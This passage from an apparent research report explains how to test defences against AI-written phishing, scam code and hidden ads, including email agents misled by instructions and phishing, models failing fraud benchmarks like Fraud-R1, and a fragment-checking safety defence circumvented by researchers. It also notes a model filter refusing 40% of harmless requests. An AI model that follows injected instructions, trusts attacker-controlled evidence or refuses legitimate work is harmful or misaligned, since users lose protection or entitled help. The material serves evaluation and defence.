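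Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate mainly because its filter blocked 40% of these harmless requests. When it did write a program, it included a scam address almost as often as GPT-5 did. A tester who reported only the first column would give a model a better score for refusing legitimate requests.

These rates don't describe everyday coding, because the researchers built the requests from scam pages and kept only those on which four models had failed. GPT-4o was one of the four, yet in a later test it gave a scam address only 50% of the time. The benchmark is useful for comparing models. The earlier figure of 4.24% is closer to the risk an ordinary programmer faces, though it is probably still too high.

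About a quarter of the 1,377 requests contain a scam address, so a model could fail just by repeating it. Excluding those requests makes little difference, and the seven rates then range from 13.8% to 48.8%.

Defences that rely on the model's own judgment helped only partly. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address, its rate fell from 50% to 29%. A general-purpose safety filter caught less than 1% of the malicious programs. The researchers recommend checking each address against a security database before the user sees the code. This would stop known scams but can miss new ones. *Scam2Prompt* found 62 phishing sites that a major blocklist had missed.

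### Telling ads from honest recommendations

Users and regulators often can't get a clean copy of an assistant, so researchers are also building software that looks for ads in the text alone. Touché, an academic project that runs contests on shared data, held one on this problem in 2025. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports how the entries did on 6,748 answers the teams had not seen. A model had inserted ads into 2,055 of them.

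The contest ranked detectors by F1, a score that combines the share of ads a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The winner scored 0.77. It found 76% of the ads and, judging by its results, wrongly flagged about 9% of the answers without ads. The runner-up scored 0.64. It found only 47% of the ads but wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the answers without ads.

The runner-up could easily be the better choice in practice, because 30% of the test answers contained ads and the share is probably much lower in most real use. If 100 of 10,000 answers contain an ad, the winner would find 76 of them and wrongly flag about 880 ad-free answers, while the runner-up would find 47 and wrongly flag about 35.

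Detectors can also do much better in their developers' own tests than in a contest. *JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), by the team that built the winning detector, reported F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 in the team's own tests. In the contest, another of the team's entries flagged almost every answer as an ad. This is probably because the contest's training data came from an older collection in which GPT-4 had written all the ads, while several models had written those in the hidden test.

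Advertisers can change their writing style as well as their language model. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested detectors on ads that appealed to emotions or placed a product among several alternatives. Detectors trained to locate the advertised product in the text still performed well, but the small detectors an ad blocker would need, which can run on a user's own device, did not.

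The next contest also let teams mark the advertising text or remove it. In an example from the instructions for Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, someone asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The original answer recommends three machines and calls one "a great choice", and the inserted ad promotes a tea bottle. A detector that looks for praise would flag the honest recommendation along with the ad, but if it marks the exact text, a person can see what triggered it. Touché has both people and a model rate the cleaned answer for fluency, relevance and correctness, so a detector that also deletes the coffee machine recommendations should lose points.

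To measure how often a detector mistakes honest recommendations for advertising, testers need many honest answers that warmly recommend a product, especially answers to people who asked for a recommendation. They should report the share of these that the detector flags, separately from its errors on answers that mention no products. It also helps to include pairs of answers that mention the same product, one because an advertiser paid and the other because the product suits the question. If the wording is identical, no detector can distinguish them by their text alone, so the tester needs a clean copy or a record of payment.

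A search for poisoned memories can raise false alarms in the same way. A saved note to prefer a certain supplier may have come from a hidden instruction or from the user, so the tester has to find out which before counting it as an attack.

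## Testing filters, detectors and other defences against an attacker who adapts

Detectors of hidden advertising can fail when a different language model writes the ads, even if nobody designed those ads to evade detection. Phishing is harder to filter, because a criminal can change a blocked message and try again.

### The lesson from earlier defences

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reviews a decade of attempts to protect neural networks from inputs designed to fool them. Later work showed that most of these defences were flawed, often by using attacks that already existed when the defence was published. A common mistake was to test a defence only against attacks that were not adapted to it.

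To show that language models were heading the same way, Schwinn and colleagues picked a recent defence against harmful requests. It cuts each request into all its possible fragments, has a model check every fragment, and refuses if any looks harmful. Its developers presented this as a certified guarantee, because any harmful instruction would be among the fragments. Schwinn and colleagues got around it in much less than a day by starting from an instruction that looked harmless. Their one counterexample is enough to break the guarantee, but they can't say how often the defence would fail, because they tried only one request and didn't have the defence's own code.

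The guarantee depended on the attacker always including a plainly harmful instruction. Schwinn and colleagues argue that defences built on narrower assumptions like this are more likely to break when someone drops one of them. They therefore want testers to restrict the attacker as little as is realistic.

A fixed test also overstates how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts, because the score is an average over all the attacks in the test, while the attacker can choose the most effective one. Suppose 90% of the test emails are of a type that a filter always catches, and 10% are of a type that it catches half the time. The filter scores 95%. An attacker who discovers the second type will send only that type, and half of those emails will arrive.

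Testers should therefore try a defence against someone who knows how it works. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule for more than a century, because secrets leak. An attacker can often buy a commercial spam filter and study it.

### Running an adaptive test

Adapting to a filter no longer takes much skill, because attackers can buy kits like the one Udinmwen described in November 2026. A tester can automate the same process on the organisation's own systems, using harmless links and dedicated test mailboxes.

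The result of a test depends on what the simulated attacker can see. If the filter returns a suspicion score, the attacker can tell which changes help, even when the message is still blocked. A real outsider usually learns only whether a message reached a mailbox they control. Testers should ideally run the test both ways, with scores to find weaknesses and with only delivery results to estimate how soon an outsider would find them.

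Retries affect the results here, as they do in tests of refusals, so a tester should report the attacker's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts. A spear phisher also needs a way of rewriting that works on thousands of different emails, so the tester should check whether a change that gets one email past the defence also works on others.

Some rewritten emails will evade detection only because they no longer work as phishing. If rewriting removes the link, or hedges the request until nobody would act on it, the result shouldn't count as a success. Testers should confirm that each email that evades detection still contains the request, and ask people to compare a sample with the originals.

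Many filters also adapt, by learning from messages that users report, so a test that keeps the filter fixed may underestimate how well the filter works. The tester can run several rounds and let the filter update between them, with the same delay as in practice. The tester has to measure false positives again in each round, because a filter can always stop a new attack by blocking more messages of every kind.

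### A model that caught 97% of phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues also tested language models as defenders. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender, subject and text of 381 emails and asked it to rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. They counted any score above 50 as a detection, and they report a detection rate of 97.25% with no false positives.

The rate comes from the 363 phishing emails in the set. Claude caught all 301 written by language models and all nine written by human experts. The ten it missed were among the 53 conventional phishing emails, which came from public databases and a researcher's inbox, so it caught 81% of that group. An attacker who knew this would go back to conventional phishing, and the share of emails getting through would rise from under 3% to 19%.

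The researchers also used the same prompt template for all 301 machine-written emails, so Claude's perfect score on them shows that it can detect emails from one template, and it could do worse on another. Claude's explanations for flagging emails often cited the sender's address. That clue would disappear if a criminal wrote from a colleague's hijacked account, as in the simulated attack on the large American university. Heiding and colleagues leave tests against deliberate evasion to future work.

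Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o, given the same emails, caught about a quarter of the phishing and wrongly flagged two of the legitimate emails. It caught one of the 50 phishing emails that Claude wrote to target invented people. A lower threshold would not have solved this, because GPT-4o gave those emails an average suspicion score of 24, compared with 22 for legitimate ones.

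In a smaller test with 20 emails, the researchers found that models caught more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose. The direct question did not increase false positives for Claude, but Mistral's model wrongly flagged many legitimate emails when asked this way, although the researchers say that false positives did not increase. A company that copies the technique should test it on its own model first.

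### Why the false positive rate decides whether a detector is usable

Only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. The filter blocked none of them, but with so few emails, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 15%, or about one legitimate email in seven. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the filter would have to process about 3,000 legitimate emails without blocking any.

That precision matters because phishing is rare. In the earlier example of a company's daily mail, one email in 1,000 was phishing and the filter caught 97% of it, so a million emails would produce 970 correct alarms. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would add 999 false alarms, making about half of all alarms wrong.

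| False positive rate | False alarms per million emails | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 51% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 15% | 149,850 | over 99% |

All four rows are compatible with the published result. A tester should therefore collect far more legitimate emails than phishing ones, and include the kinds that look most like phishing, such as genuine password resets, new invoices and first messages from strangers.

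Whether screening is worth its cost also depends on how rare phishing is. According to Heiding and colleagues, a model can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9, and most models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run. At that price, screening a million emails costs at least $3,000. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, catching 970 of the 1,000 phishing emails saves only about $310, assuming that 10% of recipients would have clicked and 2.35% of those clicks would have cost someone $136.

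Companies can lose much more than $136, though. The FBI's average loss for a business email compromise is $123,000, so preventing one would pay for screening more than 13 million emails. A company could also use a cheap filter for most of its mail and send only the uncertain cases to a language model.

### Changing the writer

An attacker can change an email's wording with almost no effort by switching to another language model. Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on phishing written by people and by models. Their main measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on the machine-written kind.

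Individual scores differed much more than the average shows. When different models wrote emails using the same workflow, SecureNet scored 0.64 on Llama's emails and 0.20 on DeepSeek's. PhishingV3, an industrial detector, scored 0.50 on emails by GPT-5.4 and 0.05 on emails by DeepSeek. Scores also varied with the rewriting method. ScamLLM, another academic detector, scored 0.57 on emails rewritten with one method and 0.01 on emails rewritten with another.

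Chen and colleagues did not retrain the released detectors on the new emails, so a company that keeps its filter up to date might do better. But a tester should still report the worst result across writers as well as the average, because if a company relied only on PhishingV3, an attacker would only need to find out that DeepSeek's emails get through.

### Email assistants that follow a bad rule

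Some companies let a language model act on incoming mail, so a model that fails to detect a phishing email may open the link itself. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tests 11 models with ten sets of standing instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

The 97% failure rate mentioned earlier came from GPT-4o-mini when it was told only to work efficiently and avoid delays, as any company might instruct it, although the paper at one point attributes such failures to "adversarially optimized" instructions. When told to put security first, the same model missed less than 1% of the phishing. Across all 11 models, the security-first instruction let only 7% of the phishing through but also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails.

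A more specific instruction seemed to solve the problem. It told the models to compare the domain in the sender's address with the domain in the link and treat a match as a sign that the email was genuine. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and wrongly blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail.

But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. The phishing set included 73 emails like this, with links to real phishing sites. The table shows the average share that the 11 models caught.

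| Instruction | Other phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Check that the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |

The instruction to compare domains made the models worse at catching these 73 emails than they were with hardly any guidance, because they correctly applied the rule to evidence that the attacker controlled. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of the emails. When models gave longer explanations for letting such an email through, 98% of those explanations cited the matching domains as evidence that it was genuine.

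The test also overstated how well the rule handles legitimate mail, because the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails tested. In real offices, colleagues often share links to outside services. On another 100 legitimate emails with different domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. A tester who used only the main set would have approved a configuration that often stops people from sharing documents.

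An instruction allowing models to block an email despite a match helped some models and made others unusable. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on the 73 emails rose from 30% to 77%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught almost all of them but blocked more than half of the legitimate mail. It isn't safe to copy an instruction from one model to another without repeating the test.

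The paper then argues that instructions alone can't solve the problem. Its evidence is a retest of ten emails that had passed the improved instruction on three models. When the same models were given these emails again, they passed between seven and nine times out of ten. This test is nearly circular because the author chose emails that had already passed, so it shows that the failures are repeatable but not how common they are.

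The argument itself is still convincing, because a model given only the text of an email can't check how old a domain is or whether the company has ever dealt with the sender. The paper recommends giving the model tools to look these things up. Attackers could respond by buying older domains or hijacking a real supplier's account, but both are harder than registering a new domain.

### Repeated pressure on an assistant

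A scammer who gets a doubtful reply can add reassuring details or a deadline. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 models respond to such follow-ups. It based 2,141 messages in English and Chinese on 146 real frauds. A model then wrote three follow-ups to each, one to build credibility, one to create urgency and one to appeal to emotion, bringing the total to 8,564 messages.

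In each test, the model either advised a user or played the person being targeted. Overall, the share of frauds that the models recognised and resisted ranged from 38.92% (GLM-3-turbo) to 92.55% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They did much worse as the target. GPT-4o resisted 77% of fake job offers as an adviser but 1.3% as the target, and 11 of the 15 models resisted fewer than 2% of these offers as the target.

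Some of those failures may be accurate role-play, since a model told to play an eager job seeker might respond as that person would. But the result is still a warning for companies building agents that apply for jobs or make purchases for someone, because such an agent needs to represent the user without adopting the user's trust in strangers.

The benchmark is less demanding than its several rounds suggest. In Yang and colleagues' procedure, a model receives the next message only if it asks for more details. Once it recognises the fraud, it passes and faces no further persuasion. The follow-ups are also prepared in advance, so they don't respond to the model's objections. A harder test would have another model play the scammer and continue after each refusal for a fixed number of turns.

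*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* also points out that *Fraud-R1* doesn't analyse false positives. A model that called every message a fraud would get a perfect score. To catch this, a tester could add honest job offers and genuine requests from relatives, with follow-up messages as insistent as the fraudulent ones.

### Marking what a model writes

A filter could look for a hidden mark left by the model that wrote an email, instead of looking for signs of phishing. In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to add such a mark whenever they write phishing. The developer would build this in before releasing the model, so criminals who downloaded it would unknowingly label their own emails.

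In the simplest version, the model tags an email with an invisible character when the request contains the phrase "phishing email". Ordinary software can find the character almost instantly, while a language model took five to seven minutes to check the same emails. With the most direct training method, detection was close to 100%, and the models hardly ever tagged safe emails.

That result depends on attackers using the phrase "phishing email". When requests described such an email without using the phrase, the same method caught between 0.4% and 14% of the output, depending on the model and training settings. People already phrase requests this way to avoid refusals, so the method would miss even attackers who had never heard of it.

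With another training method, Llama 3 detected 82% to 99% of phishing emails, but it had correctly passed fewer than 20% of the safe emails in the main test. A model that flags nearly everything will also flag most phishing, so the high detection rate is little evidence that this method holds up better. Qwen 2.5, trained the same way, detected only 35% to 43%.

Pang and colleagues also simulated a criminal who retrains the model. They trained it lightly on only 250 phishing emails and did not try to remove the tag, but detection in the simplest version still fell by more than 30%. Tags hidden in the choice of words survived better, but finding them means running the model on every email, which took several hundred times longer than searching for the invisible character.

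The researchers concede that criminals who know about a defence like this can easily remove it by retraining the model. It would therefore fail a test against an informed attacker, and criminals could also keep using models released without tags. Tags might still help to catch careless criminals with little effort, as long as nobody treats an untagged email as safe.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the message

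A company can also make a stolen password less useful to a criminal by requiring passkeys or hardware security keys, often called phishing-resistant login. The user's device holds a secret key tied to the real site's address and uses it to answer a challenge from the site. On a fake site with a different address, the device has no key to use, however convincing the page looks. A code sent by text message is weaker protection, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the criminal can then use it on the real site.

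Better phishing emails don't weaken phishing-resistant login, but attackers can look for a way around it. Many accounts still accept a password as a backup, or let someone regain access through a helpdesk. A tester should try every way into an account and report the share of accounts that still have a weak login or recovery method. Phishing-resistant login also doesn't stop a criminal from taking over a session after the user has logged in, or from asking for money directly.

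A company can guard against fraudulent requests for money by checking the payment itself. When an email says that a supplier has changed banks, the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a number from her own records, and a second person approves the change. This works whether or not anyone finds the email suspicious. An attacker who knows about the check would try to get around it, for example by sending a new phone number for the supplier a few weeks earlier or claiming that the payment can't wait. A company can test the check by sending staff fake changes of bank details, with management's approval, and counting how many reach the point of payment without the call. The test should include urgent requests from senior managers, since staff are most likely to skip the check for those.

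Publishing less about staff gives attackers less to personalise with. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting a person's public information by whether it is useful to that person, to attackers, to both or to neither. People could then start by deleting what helps only attackers. The researchers haven't tested whether this reduces clicks, and partial deletion may do little, because staff in Braunschweig with short profiles clicked on personalised emails at least as often as those with long ones. Removing particular facts, such as who works with whom on which project, may help more, because the American workers surveyed found the most detailed emails the most convincing. Researchers could test whether trimming helps by shortening randomly chosen staff pages, then sending all staff personalised test emails.

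Most organisations rely on training, although large trials have found little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees randomly assigned to receive training after a mistake failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training pages, which may partly explain the result.

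*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites another trial, in which Rozema and Davis compared lectures and interactive lessons among 12,511 employees. Neither significantly reduced clicks. In a trial that large, a substantial benefit would probably have shown up.

These results concern common forms of training, so they don't rule out better ones. Heiding and colleagues propose building the same profiles that attackers could, and using them to teach each person which lures they are most likely to fall for. Training might also be worthwhile if it gets people to report phishing sooner. But a company shouldn't count on its annual course to keep employees from falling for phishing emails that its filter misses.

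### Cost per success as a common yardstick

It is hard to compare a filter's detection rate with the effect of a training course or a login system. One solution is to express each defence as the amount an attacker must spend for one success. Building on the earlier model of an attacker's costs, the cost of a click is:

cost per click = k / (c × (1 − b))

As before, k is the cost per message and c is the click rate, and b is the share of messages the defence blocks. Without a filter, a click costs $0.30 at $0.03 per message and a 10% click rate.

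| Share blocked | Cost per click |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.30 |
| 90% | $3 |
| 97% | $10 |
| 99% | $30 |
| 99.9% | $300 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the attacker's cost per click by ten, because only a tenth as many messages get through. Using the earlier estimates of a click's value, blocking 90% leaves the campaign barely profitable in the middle case, where a click is worth $3.20. Blocking 99% makes it unprofitable even in the highest case, where a click is worth $10.74. Training that lowers the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, in line with the hospital trial, raises the cost per click only from $0.30 to $0.36.

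These figures assume that the attacker keeps sending the same messages. Suppose the attacker spends another two cents rewriting each message, and the filter then blocks 80% instead of 99%. An adaptive test would show a cost of $2.50 per click ($0.05 / (0.10 × 0.20)), compared with $30 in an ordinary test. If finding a version that gets past the filter also costs a fixed sum, such as $500 for test accounts, the tester should spread that sum over the messages the attacker can send before the filter starts blocking that version.

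The click rate has to be measured on messages that got past the filter. The emails in the Braunschweig trial did not go through the filter, so its 10% click rate may be too high for emails that an attacker has toned down to get through. It could also be too low if the filter would mostly have stopped the clumsy emails.

Multiplying the miss rates of several defences can also give a misleading estimate of how well they work together. Two filters that each block 90% of an attacker's messages will together stop 99% only if their mistakes are independent. Filters that look for the same signs will miss many of the same messages, so the tester should run the defences together on the same adaptive attack.

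It also helps to measure an attack's success by the outcome closest to the actual loss, such as a stolen account or a fraudulent payment, rather than by clicks. Passkeys, for example, may sharply raise an attacker's cost per stolen account without changing the cost per click. The attacker will then look for the cheapest remaining route, perhaps a fake invoice. A table of the attacker's cost per stolen account and per fraudulent payment, before and after each change in defences, would show which route to close next. The table should also record the burden on the defender, including genuine emails blocked and staff time spent on checks.

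For large payments, even an excellent filter can't make phishing unprofitable. If 2.35% of clicks led to a business email compromise worth the FBI's average of $123,000, each click would be worth about $2,900 to the attacker. If each email costs the attacker three cents, a filter would have to block 99.99% of them to raise the cost per click to that amount. Phoning the supplier to check a payment request can stop the payment even when the filter misses the email.

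## Checking the tests against real crime

If criminals can write a personalised phishing email for three cents, they should be sending more of them, and more people should be losing money as a result. A test can't show whether that is happening, because it measures what researchers achieve with a model. Criminals may use the same model for something else, use it badly or not use it at all.

It is hard to check the tests against real crime because an email doesn't show how it was written. A bookkeeper who has paid a fake invoice can give the police the message and the bank account number, but neither shows whether the fraudster typed the text, had a model correct it or left the whole job to a model. Researchers have to infer this from the wording, from victims' complaints or from the accounts that AI companies catch being used for fraud.

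### How much malicious email comes from models

Software can guess from a text's style whether a model wrote it, but it makes mistakes, and nobody has a confirmed record of which criminals' emails were written by models to check the guesses against. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) found a partial way around this problem in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of spam and fraud emails that Barracuda's products had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

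The researchers assumed that people wrote practically all emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a detector labels one of those emails AI-written, it is almost certainly wrong, so the researchers could estimate its false positive rate from the share of old emails it flagged. They also had models write a varied set of emails to measure how many the detectors would catch. They calibrated three detectors this way and ran them on the later emails.

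All three detectors showed growth in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. By the most precise detector's estimate, AI wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025. The AI-written share of spam jumped in March 2024 and has gone up and down since July 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, while the share for business email compromise changed much less.

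A detector's raw count needs correcting for both kinds of mistake:

a = (f − e) / (s − e)

Here f is the share of emails that the detector flags, e is its false positive rate, s is the share of AI-written emails it catches, and a is the true AI-written share. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and has a false positive rate of 1%. If it flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, the true AI-written shares are 63% and 16%. Both are higher than the flagged shares, which is why Hao and colleagues can call their figures conservative.

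But the false positive rate comes from emails sent in 2022 and may have risen since. A criminal's copy of a genuine company notice will trigger the detector if the company drafted that notice with a model. If the false positive rate in this example had risen to 10%, the true share would be 59% for spam, which is almost unchanged, and 6% for business email compromise, a drop of almost two-thirds.

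The sample also contains only emails that one company's filters caught. Nine of the ten detectors tested by Chen and colleagues did worse on machine-written phishing, so the filters may have missed a larger share of AI-written emails. If models wrote 30% of fraud emails, and a filter caught 90% of the human-written ones and 60% of the AI-written ones, models would account for only 22% of the caught emails. The sample could instead overstate the share of AI-written emails if filters have become especially good at spotting mass-produced AI text. Most recipients lived in countries where many people speak English, so the study provides little evidence about places where foreign criminals need the most help with the language.

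Both percentages are shares of messages, not of criminals or losses. A single program like AkiraBot can send tens of thousands of differently worded messages, so models could write half of all spam even if most spammers never used one.

The researchers also found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded copies of each other, and Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best. Hao concludes in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategy.

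This means the 51% supports the phishing trials less than it first appears to. Those trials mostly tested emails that a model had tailored to each recipient, whereas Hao and colleagues found criminals polishing and rewording emails. Real phishing also seems less personalised than test emails. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,000 emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's archive, their model judges classed 3,937 as spear phishing but found personalisation in only 8.6% of those. The same judges found it in 75% to 92% of the emails that models had written for the study. If spear phishing has to use facts about the recipient, most of the 3,937 emails don't qualify. However, an archive of known phishing probably contains few of the emails that fooled their targets, so it may be missing many of the best personalised ones.

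The April 2025 estimate is now 20 months old, but people still rely on it. Barracuda (2026) cites a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article that uses it. Some claims about later periods are bolder. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports the software company Kaseya's claim that AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025. To compare such a claim with the 51%, a reader would need to know the detector's false positive rate. Any company that still has its mail from before November 2022 could repeat the calibration and publish a new figure every few months.

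### What the FBI's complaints can show

Complaints to the police are closer to actual harm than emails caught by a filter. In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
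| All | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |

The figures for individual crimes are incomplete. Every complaint has exactly one crime type, so the counts for all types should add up to 22,364, but they come to 13,496. Even if all 8,868 missing complaints were about phishing, only 5% of phishing complaints would mention AI.

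A mention of AI doesn't mean the criminal used it. Someone who lost money to a fake company promising profits from an AI trading program would probably mention AI, even if a person wrote every message. This may partly explain why investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the losses.

Complaints can also understate the use of AI because victims don't know a model was involved, and for email this is probably the bigger problem. People may notice that a celebrity's face moves oddly in a video, but they can't tell from a well-written email whether a model wrote it. If models wrote 14% of the emails behind business email compromise complaints, as they did in Barracuda's sample, about 3,500 of those complaints would have involved AI, but only 135 mentioned it. Barracuda's filters caught the emails in its sample, while the FBI's complaints mostly concern emails that got through, but the two groups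 would have to differ enormously to explain a 25-fold gap.

The FBI agrees that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. As evidence, it says investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, while complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million. This gap doesn't show that victims failed to notice AI, because it would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use it.

Under-reporting affects the totals more than the percentages. If people report one fraud in seven whether or not AI played a part, the true losses are seven times as high, but the AI share stays at 4.3%. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation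 appears to have multiplied the FBI's numbers by the same factor. Its estimate therefore corrects for people who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was used.

No one can yet say whether AI-related fraud is growing, because the FBI's tables give no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024. The tables do cover phishing in all three years.

| Year | Phishing complaints | From people aged 60 or over | Reported losses |
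|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | 2,856 | $18.7 million |
| 2024 | 193,407 | 23,252 | $70.0 million |
| 2025 | 191,561 | 48,064 | $215.8 million |

Since models became widely available, phishing complaints have fallen by a third (first column), while losses have grown more than elevenfold. Neither comparison may be reliable, because complaints from older people rose 17-fold while everyone else's halved, and nothing similar happened in other common types of fraud. Criminals are unlikely to have turned to older people that suddenly. The FBI leaves complaints without an age out of the column for older people, so a change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI sorts them, is a more likely explanation. Such a change could have distorted the totals too.

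Figures for business email compromise have been steadier. Complaints rose 15%, from 21,489 in 2023 to 24,768 in 2025, and losses rose 3%, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion. If models had made this crime much easier, both figures would probably have risen more by now, although better defences could have hidden the effect.

### Sloppy or industrial?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) doubt that tests of what models can do predict harm well. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they argue that an evaluator also has to estimate how often criminals will use a model's abilities and how much damage they will do. Criminals are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, reaches more victims, takes little skill or gets past defences. Writing phishing emails with a model seems to meet all four conditions, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw no large rise in phishing after ChatGPT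 appeared.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite FBI figures showing no notable increase in phishing in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden fall, which it attributes to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing.

The Freenom episode is good evidence for this, because it suggests that losing a supply of free domains hurt phishers far more than being able to generate text for free helped them. But the number of attacks can stay level while each one becomes better targeted. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe criminals' adoption of models for phishing as low, and mention slow adoption as another possible explanation, in which case the increase would come later. Hao and colleagues' results now contradict the claim of low adoption for spam, though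 less so for business email compromise.

Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose. He argued that only the most trusting people reply to such emails, so the scammer wastes no time on anyone who will back out later. If that is right, a test that gives convincing emails higher scores is measuring the wrong skill. But the strategy makes sense only if conversations take up the scammer's time. A gang whose chatbot can answer 10,000 people for almost nothing has less reason to deter doubtful people, and might prefer more convincing emails.

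Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at Proofpoint, told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that the promise that AI would make attackers better, faster and stronger was "marketing nonsense". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports her main example, a business email compromise group that Proofpoint calls TA4903. The group used to send sophisticated emails posing as US government bodies. Since it adopted AI tools, its emails often don't match their own subject lines or attachments, and some have no text. Its fake websites now look simple and alike, so they are easier to recognise. Proofpoint published its own assessment, *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, on 4 December.

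The TA4903 case is useful because it compares the same group before and after it adopted AI, so differences between gangs can't explain the result, but it covers only one group. Larson's wider impression may also be skewed by selection. Analysts will notice careless uses of AI much more often than careful ones, because an email with an empty body reveals the use of AI, while a competent email by the same model looks like a person wrote it. Larson also suspects that flawless grammar makes some emails less believable, which a trial could easily test by adding a few typing errors to half of its emails.

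Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale, and those who see industrial growth mostly emphasise the same thing. INTERPOL's estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable fits this view, as do the kits that rewrite blocked emails. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has changed the speed of computer intrusions more than their basic methods. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* goes further and reports that phishing emails frequently mention job roles, reporting lines and social media activity. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.6% that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found, unless personalisation has become much more common since the archived emails were sent.

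Nearly all of these observers sell security. Kaseya, Barracuda, Sophos and Cisco, which employs Lukošiūtė and Swanda, all have products to offer, and fear of a new threat helps to sell them. Proofpoint shows how far this can pull a single company in two directions:

- On 11 November, the day Larson spoke, the company published *Europe’s Threat Landscape in 2026* (2026), which describes criminals' campaigns as "increasingly sophisticated and localised".
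- Five days later, its chief executive was urging every organisation to invest, as the headline of Moore (2026), *'Every organization has to invest in getting this right'*, puts it.
- In Proofpoint's *AI Cyber-Attacks*, an explainer for customers, AI makes traditional attacks "devastatingly more effective".
- In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented the company's findings on AI-written emails that evade detection together with its own method for detecting them.

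Larson's view deserves some extra weight because it makes a poor sales pitch. But her conclusion that defences can stay the same would still suit her employer, which already sells them.

Vendors' growth figures also need careful reading. Proofpoint reports in a sales brief that email threats to its customers grew by 94% in 2025. A count like this can rise because criminals send more emails, the company has more customers or its software catches more. If the number of customers had grown by 20%, for example, threats per customer would have risen by 62%. If criminals sent twice as many emails but each was half as likely to work, the number of victims wouldn't change.

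### The jobs criminals give to models

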